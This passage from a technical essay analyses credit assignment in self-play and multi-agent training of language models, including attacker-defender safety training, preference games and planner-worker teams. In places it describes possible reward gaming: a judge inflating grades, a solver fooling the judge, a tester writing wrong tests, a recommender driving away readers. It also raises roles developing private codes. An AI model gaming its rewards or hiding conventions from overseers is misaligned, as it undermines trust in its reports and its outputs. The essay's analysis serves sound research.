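| System | Roles | Rewards | Baseline | Return credited to each action |
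|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPIRAL* | Two players | Opposed game results | Running average for each role and game | The acting player's own |
| Yuan and colleagues | Two players | Opposed or shared game results, plus terms for format and length | Mean for each role | The acting player's own, from that turn onwards |
| Liu and colleagues | Attacker and defender | Opposed rewards for harm and refusal, plus terms for format and for keeping the request's intent | Mean for each role, then division by its spread | The acting role's own |
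| Chen and colleagues | Proposer, Solver and Judge | Proposer: quality, difficulty and format; Solver: grade and format; Judge: format | Mean for each role, then division by its spread | The acting role's own |

All four systems leave out the cross terms. In the attacker-defender game, adding the two returns would cancel the rewards for harm and refusal. Only the rewards for formatting text correctly and preserving the intent of a request would remain, so the model would learn nothing about attack or defence.

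In the three-role system, joint credit would do something worse. Let V be the Solver's average grade on a question, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Proposer's reward includes ⅓(1 − V) and the Solver's includes ½V, so their sum contains

⅓(1 − V) + ½V = ⅓ + V/6.

The sum of the rewards rises with V, so a Proposer that received this sum would no longer benefit from asking difficult questions. A Judge that received it could raise it simply by giving higher grades.

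In the actual system, the Judge's reward depends only on whether its output has the right format, so it has no incentive to inflate grades or to grade accurately. Its grading can still drift, because the Proposer's and Solver's updates change the same parameters. The Solver might also learn to write wrong answers that the Judge accepts. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.54% across tests for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small model, so any drift did not prevent the model from improving.

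Dividing by each role's spread also sets the relative size of the roles' updates. If the Judge's rewards have a spread of 0.1 and the Solver's have a spread of 0.4, the division magnifies the Judge's update four times as much as the Solver's. This adds no cross terms, but more of the change to the shared model may go toward formatting grades than it would with the raw rewards. In the attacker-defender game, the opposed rewards have equal spreads, so a difference can come only from the extra terms.

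### A guarantee for the defender

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof uses a simplified game in which a reward model scores each answer between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise this score and the attacker tries to lower it. A negative score means the answer is unsafe, and a refusal scores zero.

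The defender could always refuse, so its expected score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If it gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's expected score below zero. The attacker would gain by switching, so the two policies could not have been an equilibrium.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the reward model, because an answer counts as safe if that model scores it zero or higher. The extra rewards for format and intent are also not opposed, so the training game isn't exactly the one in the proof. Self-play with own-seat updates may not reach an equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors shows, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one exactly is difficult in practice.

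Their experiments give more direct evidence. An attacker trained with a changing defender produced attacks 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The second attacker came to rely on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. In models that had already had safety training, self-play reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%, the best result among five models and 14 tests. They also report that normalizing each role's advantages separately was critical, which is consistent with a shared baseline adding noise.

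### The same text in both roles

In all these systems, each role has its own text, so the update R₀ (S₀ − S₁) from one episode of a zero-sum game is usually not zero.

The cancellation theorem in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* concerns roles that share one text. The model reads a table of payoffs and writes a single response containing a strategy for the row player and one for the column player. Suppose the program scores response k once as the row player, with reward rₖ, and once as the column player, with reward −rₖ. GRPO then forms a group of 2G rewards:

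r₁, …, r_G, −r₁, …, −r_G.

Their mean is exactly zero, and their spread is σ = √((1/G) Σ rₖ²). If σ is zero, all the rewards are zero and there is nothing to learn. Otherwise, response k has an advantage of rₖ/σ in one role and −rₖ/σ in the other. Both advantages multiply the score of the same text, so its total contribution is

(rₖ/σ − rₖ/σ) ∇log π(yₖ) = 0.

For example, two responses with row rewards of 0.6 and −0.2 have a spread of about 0.45. The first has advantages of +1.34 and −1.34, and the second has −0.45 and +0.45. Each response's two advantages cancel, so neither response becomes more or less likely.

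The theorem leaves out the penalty that many training programs add to keep a model close to its starting version. With that penalty, the model would still move, but only back towards its starting version.

The shared text causes the cancellation, even without a pooled baseline. Suppose the program forms one group of row rewards with mean r̄ and another of column rewards with mean −r̄. Response k then has advantages proportional to rₖ − r̄ and −(rₖ − r̄), which also cancel, so separate baselines don't fix the problem. If two players write separate responses, a pooled group leaves R₀ (S₀ − S₁)/σ, and the model can learn. The theorem does not apply to SPIRAL or to the attacker-defender game.

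The paper avoids the problem by rewarding each pair of strategies for being hard to exploit. To compute the reward, it adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best reply, rescales the total to between 0 and 1, and subtracts it from 1. In rock-paper-scissors, a response in which both players always choose rock scores 0.5, because either player could gain 1 point by switching to paper. A response in which both players choose each of the three actions with equal probability scores 1.

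The model was trained on games with two or three actions per player. On games with five actions per player, the share of games in which at least one of four attempts came close to equilibrium rose from 2% to an average of 37%. The three training runs varied widely, reaching 58%, 40% and 14%. Training the model to imitate a conventional solver's solutions did better, reaching 61%.

### Preferences as a zero-sum game

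Self-play also appears in training from human preferences. A person, or a model that predicts people's choices, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Munos and colleagues (2024) treat this as a game in which each player writes a response and tries to have it chosen. Their approach, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for an equilibrium.

Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′, and P(π, μ) for the probability that a response from policy π beats one from policy μ. The two players' winning probabilities add up to one, so this is a constant-sum game. A policy playing its own copy wins half the time, however good or bad it is:

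P(π, π) = ½.

The exact joint gradient is therefore zero. To learn anything, the program has to treat the policy that writes the comparison response as fixed and follow

E[ p(y ≻ y′) ∇log π(y) ],

where both responses come from the current policy but only the first one's score appears.

Suppose the model chooses between a clear answer and a muddled one, and judges prefer the clear answer 70% of the time. If the learner writes the clear answer with probability p and its opponent does so with probability q, the learner wins with probability

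0.5 + 0.2(p − q).

The slopes in p and q cancel, as in the quiz game. With q held fixed, the slope is +0.2, so the learner writes the clear answer more often. The opponent can be a live copy of the learner, because q needs to stay fixed only while the program computes the derivative.

Preference training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the model before this stage of training. The penalty is τ times the average of log(π/π_ref), known as the KL divergence, where τ sets its strength. If the reference model writes each answer half the time and τ is 0.1, the slope becomes

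0.2 − 0.1 log( p/(1 − p) ),

which reaches zero at p = 0.88. If the program instead differentiated through both players and kept the learner's penalty, the preferences would cancel and only the penalty would remain. The model would then return to p = 0.5, however strongly the judges preferred clear answers.

### Online IPO

Identity preference optimization, or IPO, looks quite different because it has no explicit game. It takes a pair of responses and adjusts the model so that the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the other by a set amount. For a preferred response y and a rejected response y′, the loss is

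(h − 1/(2τ))², where h = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ).

In the online version, the current model writes both responses, and the program treats them as fixed data when it differentiates the loss.

To see what this optimizes, label the two responses y and y′ before the judge chooses. Averaged over the judge's choice, the slope of the loss with respect to h is

2h − (2p(y ≻ y′) − 1)/τ.

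The slope of h with respect to the parameters is the score of y minus the score of y′. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both slopes, so each response contributes equally to the average. Constants multiplied by a score average to zero, and the part that contains h averages to the gradient of the KL divergence. A step that lowers the loss therefore follows

(4/τ) ( E[ p(y ≻ y′) ∇log π(y) ] − τ ∇KL ).

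Apart from the factor 4/τ, this is the own-seat update of the penalized preference game. The loss contains both responses' scores, but the second response is credited with its own chance of winning rather than the first's, so there are no cross terms. Online IPO is therefore a form of self-play, even though the program has no explicit opponent.

Treating the sampled responses as fixed data matters here too. If the program also differentiated through the model's choice of what to write, it could lower the loss by producing pairs that are easy to fit. Once h has its best value for a pair, the remaining average loss is

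(1 − (2p(y ≻ y′) − 1)²) / (4τ²),

which is largest when the responses are equally good and smallest when the judge is certain to prefer one of them. The extra term would therefore reward the model for writing some excellent answers and some terrible ones.

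## Language models trained as a team

Several language models can also work together on one task. A planner breaks a question into smaller tasks, workers carry them out with tools such as web search, and the planner combines their reports into an answer. Training commonly rewards only the final answer, for instance with 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

If every role receives that reward, this is a team game, and the own-seat and joint gradients point in the same direction. The gradients are still noisy, because the same reward is applied to everything the roles wrote, including text that had no effect on the answer. Some designers therefore estimate how much each role contributed, and others train only the planner.

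### One episode under three designs

Suppose a user asks how many years passed between the openings of the Eiffel Tower and the Empire State Building. The planner asks worker A for the first year and worker B for the second. The workers search the web and report 1889 and 1931, and the planner correctly answers 42.

To estimate the contributions, the program hides one report at a time and lets the planner answer again. Without A's report, the planner remembers 1889 and still answers 42, so A contributed 1 − 1 = 0. Without B's report, it guesses 1930 and answers 41, so B contributed 1 − 0 = 1. The planner's own contribution is harder to define, and here it is the average of its workers' contributions. Before any baseline, the tokens receive this credit:

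| Tokens | Team reward for all roles | Estimated contributions | Only the planner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's instructions and answer | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worker A's searches and report | 1 | 0 | none |
| Worker B's searches and report | 1 | 1 | none |

No design gives credit to the web pages, because the model did not write them. The planner also reads the workers' reports, but its update credits only the words the planner wrote.

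Under the team reward, A's text becomes more likely even though it made no difference. In another episode, A's text becomes less likely because B found the wrong date. These changes average out, but only over many episodes.

### A common reward for separate models

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the team reward for every model. The authors argue that making models cooperate through individual rewards requires a complicated reward design for each one. Their method, MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimization), extends GRPO to several models. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that each model's observation is its prompt, its action is a complete response, and all models share one reward.

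The program samples a group of joint attempts at the same task and compares their returns. For each attempt, every model's update uses the same advantage. Suppose two models each write half of a program, and four attempts pass 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the tests. The average is 50%, so before normalization the first attempt has an advantage of +0.3 for both models and the last has −0.3 for both. Both halves of the last attempt therefore become less likely, even if one of them was flawless.

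The models share a reward, so these own-seat updates optimize the joint outcome even though the models have separate parameters. MAPPO has the same objective but needs a value network, which *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes as resource-intensive and unstable for language models.

Liu and colleagues report that models trained with MAGRPO cooperated effectively on writing and coding tasks. The same kind of reward also works with one shared network. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a search system, MHGPO, in which a single language model rewrites the query, ranks the results and writes the answer. The model is trained in all three roles using the reward for the final answer.

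Attempts within a group are harder to compare when the models exchange several messages. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that the attempts diverge, so later responses in the same group may answer different prompts. A worker may get an easy task in one attempt and a hard one in another, so its advantage partly reflects the planner's choice of task. This makes the update noisier but doesn't bias it.

*Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a local reward for each role to a weighted team reward. When one role writes code and another writes tests, the team reward is the share of trusted tests the code passes. A local reward can give quicker feedback but can also change the goal. For instance, if the tester earned a point for every test the code failed, it could earn points by writing incorrect tests.

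### Shapley values and what SHARP computes

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method that keeps the team reward and adds an estimate of each role's contribution. One network fills all the roles, and the prompt specifies whether it is the planner or a worker.

SHARP takes its idea of contribution from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a group's earnings. To compute it, imagine the workers joining the team one at a time, note how much each one adds on joining, and average over all possible orders. If v(S) is the result that a set S of workers achieves, then with two workers A's value is

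½ [ v(A) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(A, B) − v(B) ].

Suppose the planner answers correctly 20% of the time alone, 50% with worker A, 30% with worker B and 90% with both. A adds 0.3 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. B adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.7, the total improvement from 20% to 90%.

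With ten workers, the exact calculation needs the results of 1,024 different teams. SHARP instead removes one worker at a time from the full team, as in the Eiffel Tower example, which takes only 11 results. The two methods can disagree considerably:

| What the workers found | Shapley value of each | Effect of removing each |
|---|---|---|
| The same missing fact | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two different facts, both needed | 0.5 | 1 |

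In both rows, the planner fails with no workers and succeeds with two. If the two workers find the same fact, the planner still succeeds when either one is removed, so neither receives credit.

The total reward for a worker in SHARP is

0.9 R + 0.9 (R − R₋) + 0.1 T,

where R is the team reward, R₋ is the result with that worker's output hidden, and T measures whether its tool calls were valid. Leaving out T, worker A in the Eiffel Tower episode receives 0.9 and worker B receives 1.8. The program then compares each role's rewards across eight attempts at the same question.

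### Does the contribution term change the goal?

For a worker whose report affects only the final answer, the contribution term doesn't change the goal. R₋ is the result without the report, so it doesn't depend on what the worker wrote, and subtracting it has the same effect as subtracting a baseline:

E[ (R − R₋) S ] = E[ R S ].

Before GRPO's normalization, the worker's update points in the same direction as an update from the team reward alone. It is less noisy, because a report that made no difference receives half as much credit as one that decided the answer.

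The subtraction can bias the update if the planner used the worker's report to choose later tasks. SHARP hides that worker's output but keeps the other workers' interactions, so R₋ can still depend on the report.

The planner's contribution is the average of its workers' contributions, with negative ones counted as zero, times a scale factor. This term changes the goal because it rewards the planner for depending on its workers. If the planner could not have supplied 1889 itself, A's contribution would have been 1 and the planner's average would have risen from 0.5 to 1, although the answer would have been no better.

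Exact Shapley values would change the workers' goal too. Suppose A can check one fact carefully or two facts roughly. The careful search gives the team a 90% chance of success with B and 20% without B, while the rough search gives 80% and 60%. B is on the team, so the careful search is better. But the part of A's Shapley value that depends on its choice is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.55 for the careful search and ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.70 for the rough one. Exact Shapley credit would train A to choose the rough search, because half the weight goes to how A would do without B. SHARP's shortcut is therefore closer to the team's objective than the exact Shapley values it approximates.

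### SHARP's results

*Who Deserves the Reward?* trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. It then tested the model on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three sets from which it had seen no training questions. MATPO is an earlier method that also uses one network for both roles but relies on the team reward alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

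| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| One agent trained with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

SHARP scores 1.75 percentage points, or about 6%, higher than MATPO, the strongest of the four multi-agent methods it is compared with. The 14.05% improvement over multi-agent methods reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the average of all four, one of which is untrained.

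SHARP scores highest on all four sets, but some of the margins are small. The largest is 3.76 points, on MuSiQue, where a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points because there are only 200 questions.

The ablations, which remove parts of the method, have the same limitation. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00% without contribution credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only and 50.76% with both. The paper concludes that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other. That may be true, but the gains from each kind alone, 0.6 and 1 point, amount to one or two questions out of 200.

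Estimating contributions for every worker nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100, a reduction the paper attributes to fewer redundant steps.

After training with SHARP, about 83% of worker calls made no difference to the result. Removing the worker's output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 12.96% of cases and a wrong answer into a correct one in 4.40%.

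The estimate also depends on the answer key. In one of the paper's examples of a harmful worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner answered accordingly. Without the report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the key evidently accepts, so the worker's contribution was estimated as −1.

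### Training only the planner

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, describes an "agent swarm" in which a planner, called the orchestrator, learns to create workers and give them tasks. The workers are frozen snapshots of the model from earlier in training. The training program treats their output as observations, so only the planner's own tokens receive credit.

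The Kimi team cites unclear credit and unstable training as its reasons for freezing the workers. Whether the answer is correct doesn't show which workers did well. Freezing the workers separates the problem of dividing up the work from that of doing it.

The planner's reward combines the quality of the final result with two bonuses. The first rewards it for creating workers, because otherwise it may settle into doing everything itself. The second rewards it for subtasks that workers finish, because otherwise it could collect the first bonus by creating many workers with nothing useful to do. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training, leaving only the quality of the result.

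A limit on "critical steps" encourages the planner to divide work evenly. Each stage counts as the planner's steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the planner takes one step and three workers take 10, 10 and 40, the stage counts as 41 steps. If the workers take 20 each, it counts as 21, although the total work is the same.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. The single agent scored 74.9% when it could discard its accumulated history, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 to 3.5 points. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent scored 72.7%. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

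These comparisons with a single agent support using a swarm, but they do not test whether the workers should be frozen. SHARP's ablations do not test this either, because they remove contribution credit from a role without freezing it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats Kimi's reported scale of up to 100 workers as the company's own figure, which nobody has independently reproduced.

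### Frozen workers and frozen opponents

Like any snapshot, frozen workers give the planner a fixed objective, which is the team's expected reward with those workers. The planner can raise that reward only as far as the workers' current abilities allow. For example, if the frozen workers succeed with 80% of detailed instructions and 50% of brief ones, the planner learns to write detailed instructions, even if the workers could learn to succeed with 95% of brief ones.

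Freezing an opponent has a different effect. Let g be the slope of the learner's return in its own parameters and h its slope in the other player's parameters. If both players take a small step of size η along their own-seat gradients, the learner's return changes by approximately

η (|g|² + |h|²) in a team game,
η (|g|² − |h|²) in a two-player zero-sum game.

Freezing the other player removes the term with |h|². In a team, this loses the improvement that the workers would have made. In a zero-sum game, an improving opponent would have lowered the learner's results, so freezing the opponent can make the learner look better in training than it does against opponents that adapt.

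A planner can also keep the same frozen workers after training, in which case its training score is a fair guide to its later performance. This is less true of a program that learns to beat a frozen opponent, because it usually has to face other opponents later.

### Stability and private conventions

The evidence on stability is mixed. MATPO trained a planner and its workers together on the team reward and raised the average score from 26.34% to 30.81%, so joint training can work without crediting each agent for its own contribution. On GAIA-text, MATPO's accuracy fluctuated over 180 training steps while SHARP's rose steadily, which suggests better credit assignment helps. But a result with an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about a trillion-parameter planner directing up to 100 workers.

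Roles that learn together can also develop private conventions, as in Hanabi. A planner might use "check this briefly" for questions about dates, and the workers might learn to look only at encyclopedias when they read that phrase. The team reward favours any such code that works. SHARP's contribution term does not discourage it, because a report produced using the code still contributes to the answer. Separate models trained with MAGRPO could also develop such a code.

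Frozen workers cannot learn a new code, but the planner can still adapt to their quirks. For example, it might always end its instructions with a question mark if that makes these workers search more thoroughly. The Kimi team began training with small workers and later switched to larger ones, which may have made the planner less dependent on any one kind of worker.

Pairing a planner from one training run with workers from another would show how much a team relies on private conventions. SHARP's experiments test teams on new questions but not with new partners, so the drop from 9,100 to 8,300 tokens could mean that the roles stopped using unnecessary words or that they developed a shorthand other workers would misread.

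## What stopping the gradient leaves open

Leaving the cross terms out of an update removes one way a seat's return can shape another seat's behaviour, but other ways remain. A programmer can train policies without using scores, by comparing their results and keeping the best, or can connect two seats' networks so that derivatives pass from one to the other. Even a policy trained without cross terms may later help its copies in a situation the training did not cover.

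### Changing one seat or every seat

A method that keeps the best of several policies has no gradient to stop, but the programmer still has to choose which policy fills the other seats during each trial. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the current policy cooperates with probability 0.5 and the method tries 0.6 and 0.4. If each candidate plays both seats, the 0.6 candidate earns 2.44 and the 0.4 candidate earns 2.04. Dividing the difference in payoff by the 0.2 difference in probability gives a slope of +2, the same as the joint learner's. If each candidate plays one seat against the current policy, the 0.6 candidate earns 2.1 and the 0.4 candidate earns 2.4. The slope is then −1.5, the own-seat derivative.

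The same trials in the other two small games give these results:

| Game | Candidate in both seats: return at 0.6 and 0.4 | Slope | Candidate in one seat: return at 0.6 and 0.4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrobe | 0.36 and 0.16 | +1 | 0.30 and 0.20 | +0.5 |
| Quiz | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.10 and −0.10 | +1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.44 and 2.04 | +2 | 2.10 and 2.40 | −1.5 |

In the quiz, a candidate that plays both seats always earns 0, so selection would not favor good players over bad ones. A selection method for competitive games therefore has to match each candidate against an opponent other than a copy of itself.

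Evolution strategies extend these trials to networks with many parameters. The program adds a random change ε to the parameters, plays some episodes and records the result F(θ + ε). It repeats this with many different changes and then moves θ along the average of

F(θ + ε) ε / σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the change to each parameter. For small changes, F(θ + ε) is roughly F(θ) + ε·∇F. The part with F(θ) averages to zero because the changes do, which leaves ∇F. The method thus estimates the gradient of whatever F measures. If θ + ε plays every seat and F is the total return, that is the joint gradient. If θ + ε plays one seat at a time, the others keep θ, and F is the return of the changed seat, it is the own-seat gradient averaged over the seats. The simplest code loads the changed parameters once and lets them play a whole game, so a programmer can end up with the joint version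 without having chosen it.

Mixtures are possible too. If a candidate plays a share r of its games against its own copy and the rest against the current policy, its slope in the prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.5 is

−1.5 + 3.5r.

Cooperation pays once r exceeds 3/7, or about 43% of the games.

In a tournament, the candidates play one another, so the candidate at 0.4 earns 2.76 from the candidate at 0.6, which earns only 1.76. Even if each candidate also plays its own copy equally often, the less cooperative one wins, averaging 2.4 against the other's 2.1. Both candidates face the same mix of opponents, so the tournament gives the same result as changing one seat.

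### Selection on top of gradient training

Population-based training combines selection with gradients. It trains many learners in parallel, and after a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Selection forms an outer loop around the inner loop of the learners' own updates.

The inner and outer loops can favor different policies. Suppose two learners start at p = 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and follow their own-seat derivatives in self-play, one with a step size of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. After four steps, the fast learner always defects and earns 1, while the slow one still cooperates 44% of the time and earns 2.13. An outer loop that ranks learners by their self-play returns would replace the fast learner with a copy of the slow one. If it instead ranked them by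 their returns against a common opponent at p = 0.5, it would favor the fast learner, which would earn 3 while the slow one earned 2.34.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs, and tested how an outer loop changes what these learners do. A news recommender, for example, could become more accurate by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the incentive to change inputs in this way hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and training.

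One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated last time** | 0 | ½ |
| **Defected last time** | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by half a point now and lowers it by a whole point at the next step. The agent has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting, and it doesn't observe its previous move. It learns by REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so each action receives credit only for the reward that immediately follows it.

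This one-player problem has the same structure as self-play with two seats, with the previous move in place of the partner. If the agent cooperates with probability p now and cooperated with probability q last time, its average reward is

q − p/2 − ½.

The slope in p is −½ and the slope in q is +1. A discount factor of zero leaves out the slope in q, just as an own-seat update leaves out the cross term, so the agent learns to defect. With a method that changed p at every step and compared the results, the measured slope would be +½ and the agent would learn to cooperate.

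Krueger and colleagues found that agents almost never learned to cooperate without an outer loop, but often did when population-based training was the outer loop, even though it ranked them only by their reward on the last step of each interval. Cooperation was more common with shorter intervals and with larger populations, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners. Designers might believe that setting the discount factor to zero had made such a system short-sighted, when the outer loop's selection had undone that effect.

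Selection can favour cooperation even when the interval is a single step and the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the inner loop's, because a learner's current policy is usually the one that chose its previous move. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to start from the better row of the table.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns ½, so selection copies it over another agent. On the next step the copy earns ½, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector falls to −½. They write that the cycle then repeats, but by their own rules both defectors earn −½ on the third step, less than the three cooperators. Selection replaces one defector on that step and the remaining one two steps later, so defection dies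 out, which supports their conclusion even better than they suggest.

They also separated the two explanations, a longer horizon and the link between present and past moves. To isolate the longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximized the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step. To isolate the link between moves, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and mostly picks the action with the higher average. If the previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. In a long run of cooperation, though, most cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0, so the two averages can end up almost equal.

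Ten of 30 Q-learning agents settled into cooperating most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. The experimenters had set the starting state to cooperation and given each agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Without these, the agents always learned to defect. The effect is fragile, but it shows that a discount factor of zero does not by itself guarantee own-seat credit. The method must also distinguish the reward that an action causes from the reward that tends to accompany it.

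Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner then plays against a move that some other learner made, and its cooperation benefits whichever learner arrives next. In effect, this replaces a trial in both seats with a trial in one. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, although up to 20% of moves were still cooperative with ten learners and an interval of one step. All the Q-learning agents learned to defect.

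In a simulated news service, population-based training with 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further. The remedy, swapping the recommenders among copies of the service, had no clear effect on this change. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies had developed different readerships, so a recommender suited to one no longer suited the next.

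### Derivatives that pass through a message

Selection reaches the other seats by changing their parameters. A derivative can also reach them directly if one seat's network feeds its output into another's. Derivatives don't pass through sampled moves, but if the first seat sends a real number m, and the second seat's loss L₁ depends on it, ordinary backpropagation continues into the first seat's parameters:

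∂L₁/∂θ₀ = (∂L₁/∂m)(∂m/∂θ₀).

The first seat then learns to send messages that lower the second seat's loss, unless the programmer prevents it.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) presents two methods, only one of which passes gradients between agents. In RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), a message is an action like any other. Each agent estimates the return from every possible message and usually sends the one with the highest estimate. In DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), the agents send real numbers during training, and the receiver's error passes back through the message into the sender's network. After training, the program rounds each message to 0 or 1. To prepare the agents for this rounding, the program adds noise to the messages during training, which pushes the sender to use values far enough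 apart that the receiver can still distinguish them.

A small problem in their appendix shows why the path helps. The sender sees a random bit and sends a message. The receiver sees another random bit and chooses between two actions. Both earn +1 or −1, and which action earns +1 depends on both bits. Until the receiver has learned to use the message, they earn +1 half the time whatever the sender does. Every message therefore has the same average return of 0, so the sender gets no learning signal under RIAL.

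To see what DIAL adds, let x be +1 or −1 according to the sender's bit, and let k be +1 or −1 according to the receiver's bit and action, so that the reward is kx. Suppose the receiver's untrained network happens to respond weakly to the message and predicts a reward of 0.1km. The squared error is (kx − 0.1km)², and since k² = 1, its slope in m is

−0.2(x − 0.1m).

The slope no longer depends on k, so it has the same sign whichever bit the receiver saw and whichever action it took. Lowering the error moves m up when x is +1 and down when x is −1, so the sender learns to reveal its bit. If the receiver's network didn't respond to the message at all, the slope would be zero and the sender wouldn't learn under DIAL either.

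In their experiments, DIAL learned faster or reached better results than RIAL. One task was a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only by switching a light on or off. They win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, but DIAL with shared parameters found it considerably sooner than RIAL. With four, DIAL with shared parameters did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In another task, two players each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging four useful one-bit messages. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn the task.

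Gradients can pass between agents even when the agents share no parameters. Foerster and colleagues also ran DIAL with a separate network for each agent, and the receiver's error still trained the sender. A later variant in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each agent one network for actions and another for messages. The team reward trains the action networks, and their gradients then pass back into the message networks of all the agents that sent them messages.

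All these tasks had shared rewards, so they show that a path between seats can make a team learn better, but not what it does between seats with different interests. The path in DIAL carries the error in the receiver's prediction of its return, so it trains the sender to make that prediction more accurate. Better predictions usually lead to better choices, but lowering the error is a different objective from raising the return, so the path isn't quite a cross term.

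When seats have different interests, a gradient path between them could completely change the outcome. Suppose a car dealer's network sends a valuation m to a buyer's network, and the buyer pays that amount. The car is worth 10 and the dealer sends 12. If the buyer's loss is (m − 10)², its slope in m is +4, so backpropagation lowers the valuation towards 10. The dealer's return rises by 1 for every unit added to m, so an own-seat update raises m. A programmer who forgets to block the gradient from the buyer's loss would get a dealer that sends unusually accurate valuations, and might wrongly conclude that honesty was the dealer's most profitable strategy.

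However, the program should not stop every derivative at the message. The dealer's return depends on how the buyer responds to m, so if the buyer's network is differentiable, the dealer can learn from a derivative that passes through it. The own-seat gradient keeps this derivative. For the dealer's return, the program should hold the buyer's parameters constant but let the derivative pass through the buyer's network to the message. For the buyer's loss, it should stop the derivative at the message. Which player's return changes which player's parameters matters more than the route the derivative takes.

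Language models that exchange text are closer to RIAL. They sample each word, which blocks the derivative, so cross terms appear only if a programmer adds them.

### Optimizing through one argument

The pattern of following one path of influence and ignoring another goes beyond games. Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) describes a Nash equilibrium in this way. In the notation of the small games, a shared policy p* is an equilibrium if p = p* maximizes

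J(p, p*).

The policy appears twice in J(p, p), once as the player's own behaviour and once because the others' behaviour depends on it. The equilibrium condition maximizes over the first argument and treats the second as given. Maximizing J(p, p) would vary both arguments.

Demski calls the first kind of optimization partial agency and the second full agency, and he compares the first to a stop-gradient. He also points out that it is odd to train a policy as if the other players won't know it and react to it, if in fact they will. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whom others know to go straight can make them swerve. The other player then adapts to the policy instead of copying it, which is the kind of influence that opponent shaping uses.

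Demski argues that selection processes usually produce partial agents by default. We might instead expect partial agency to be unstable, because selection would favour any variant that stumbled on the ignored path and did better by using it. In his main example, a network learns to answer a series of questions, and a slightly worse answer to the first would make the second much easier. Training lowers the weight of whatever produced the worse first answer and raises the weight of whatever produced the good second answer, which may be a different part of the network. Parts that exploit the easier question without having helped to make it easier therefore grow at the expense of the part that did, until the network stops giving the worse first answer.

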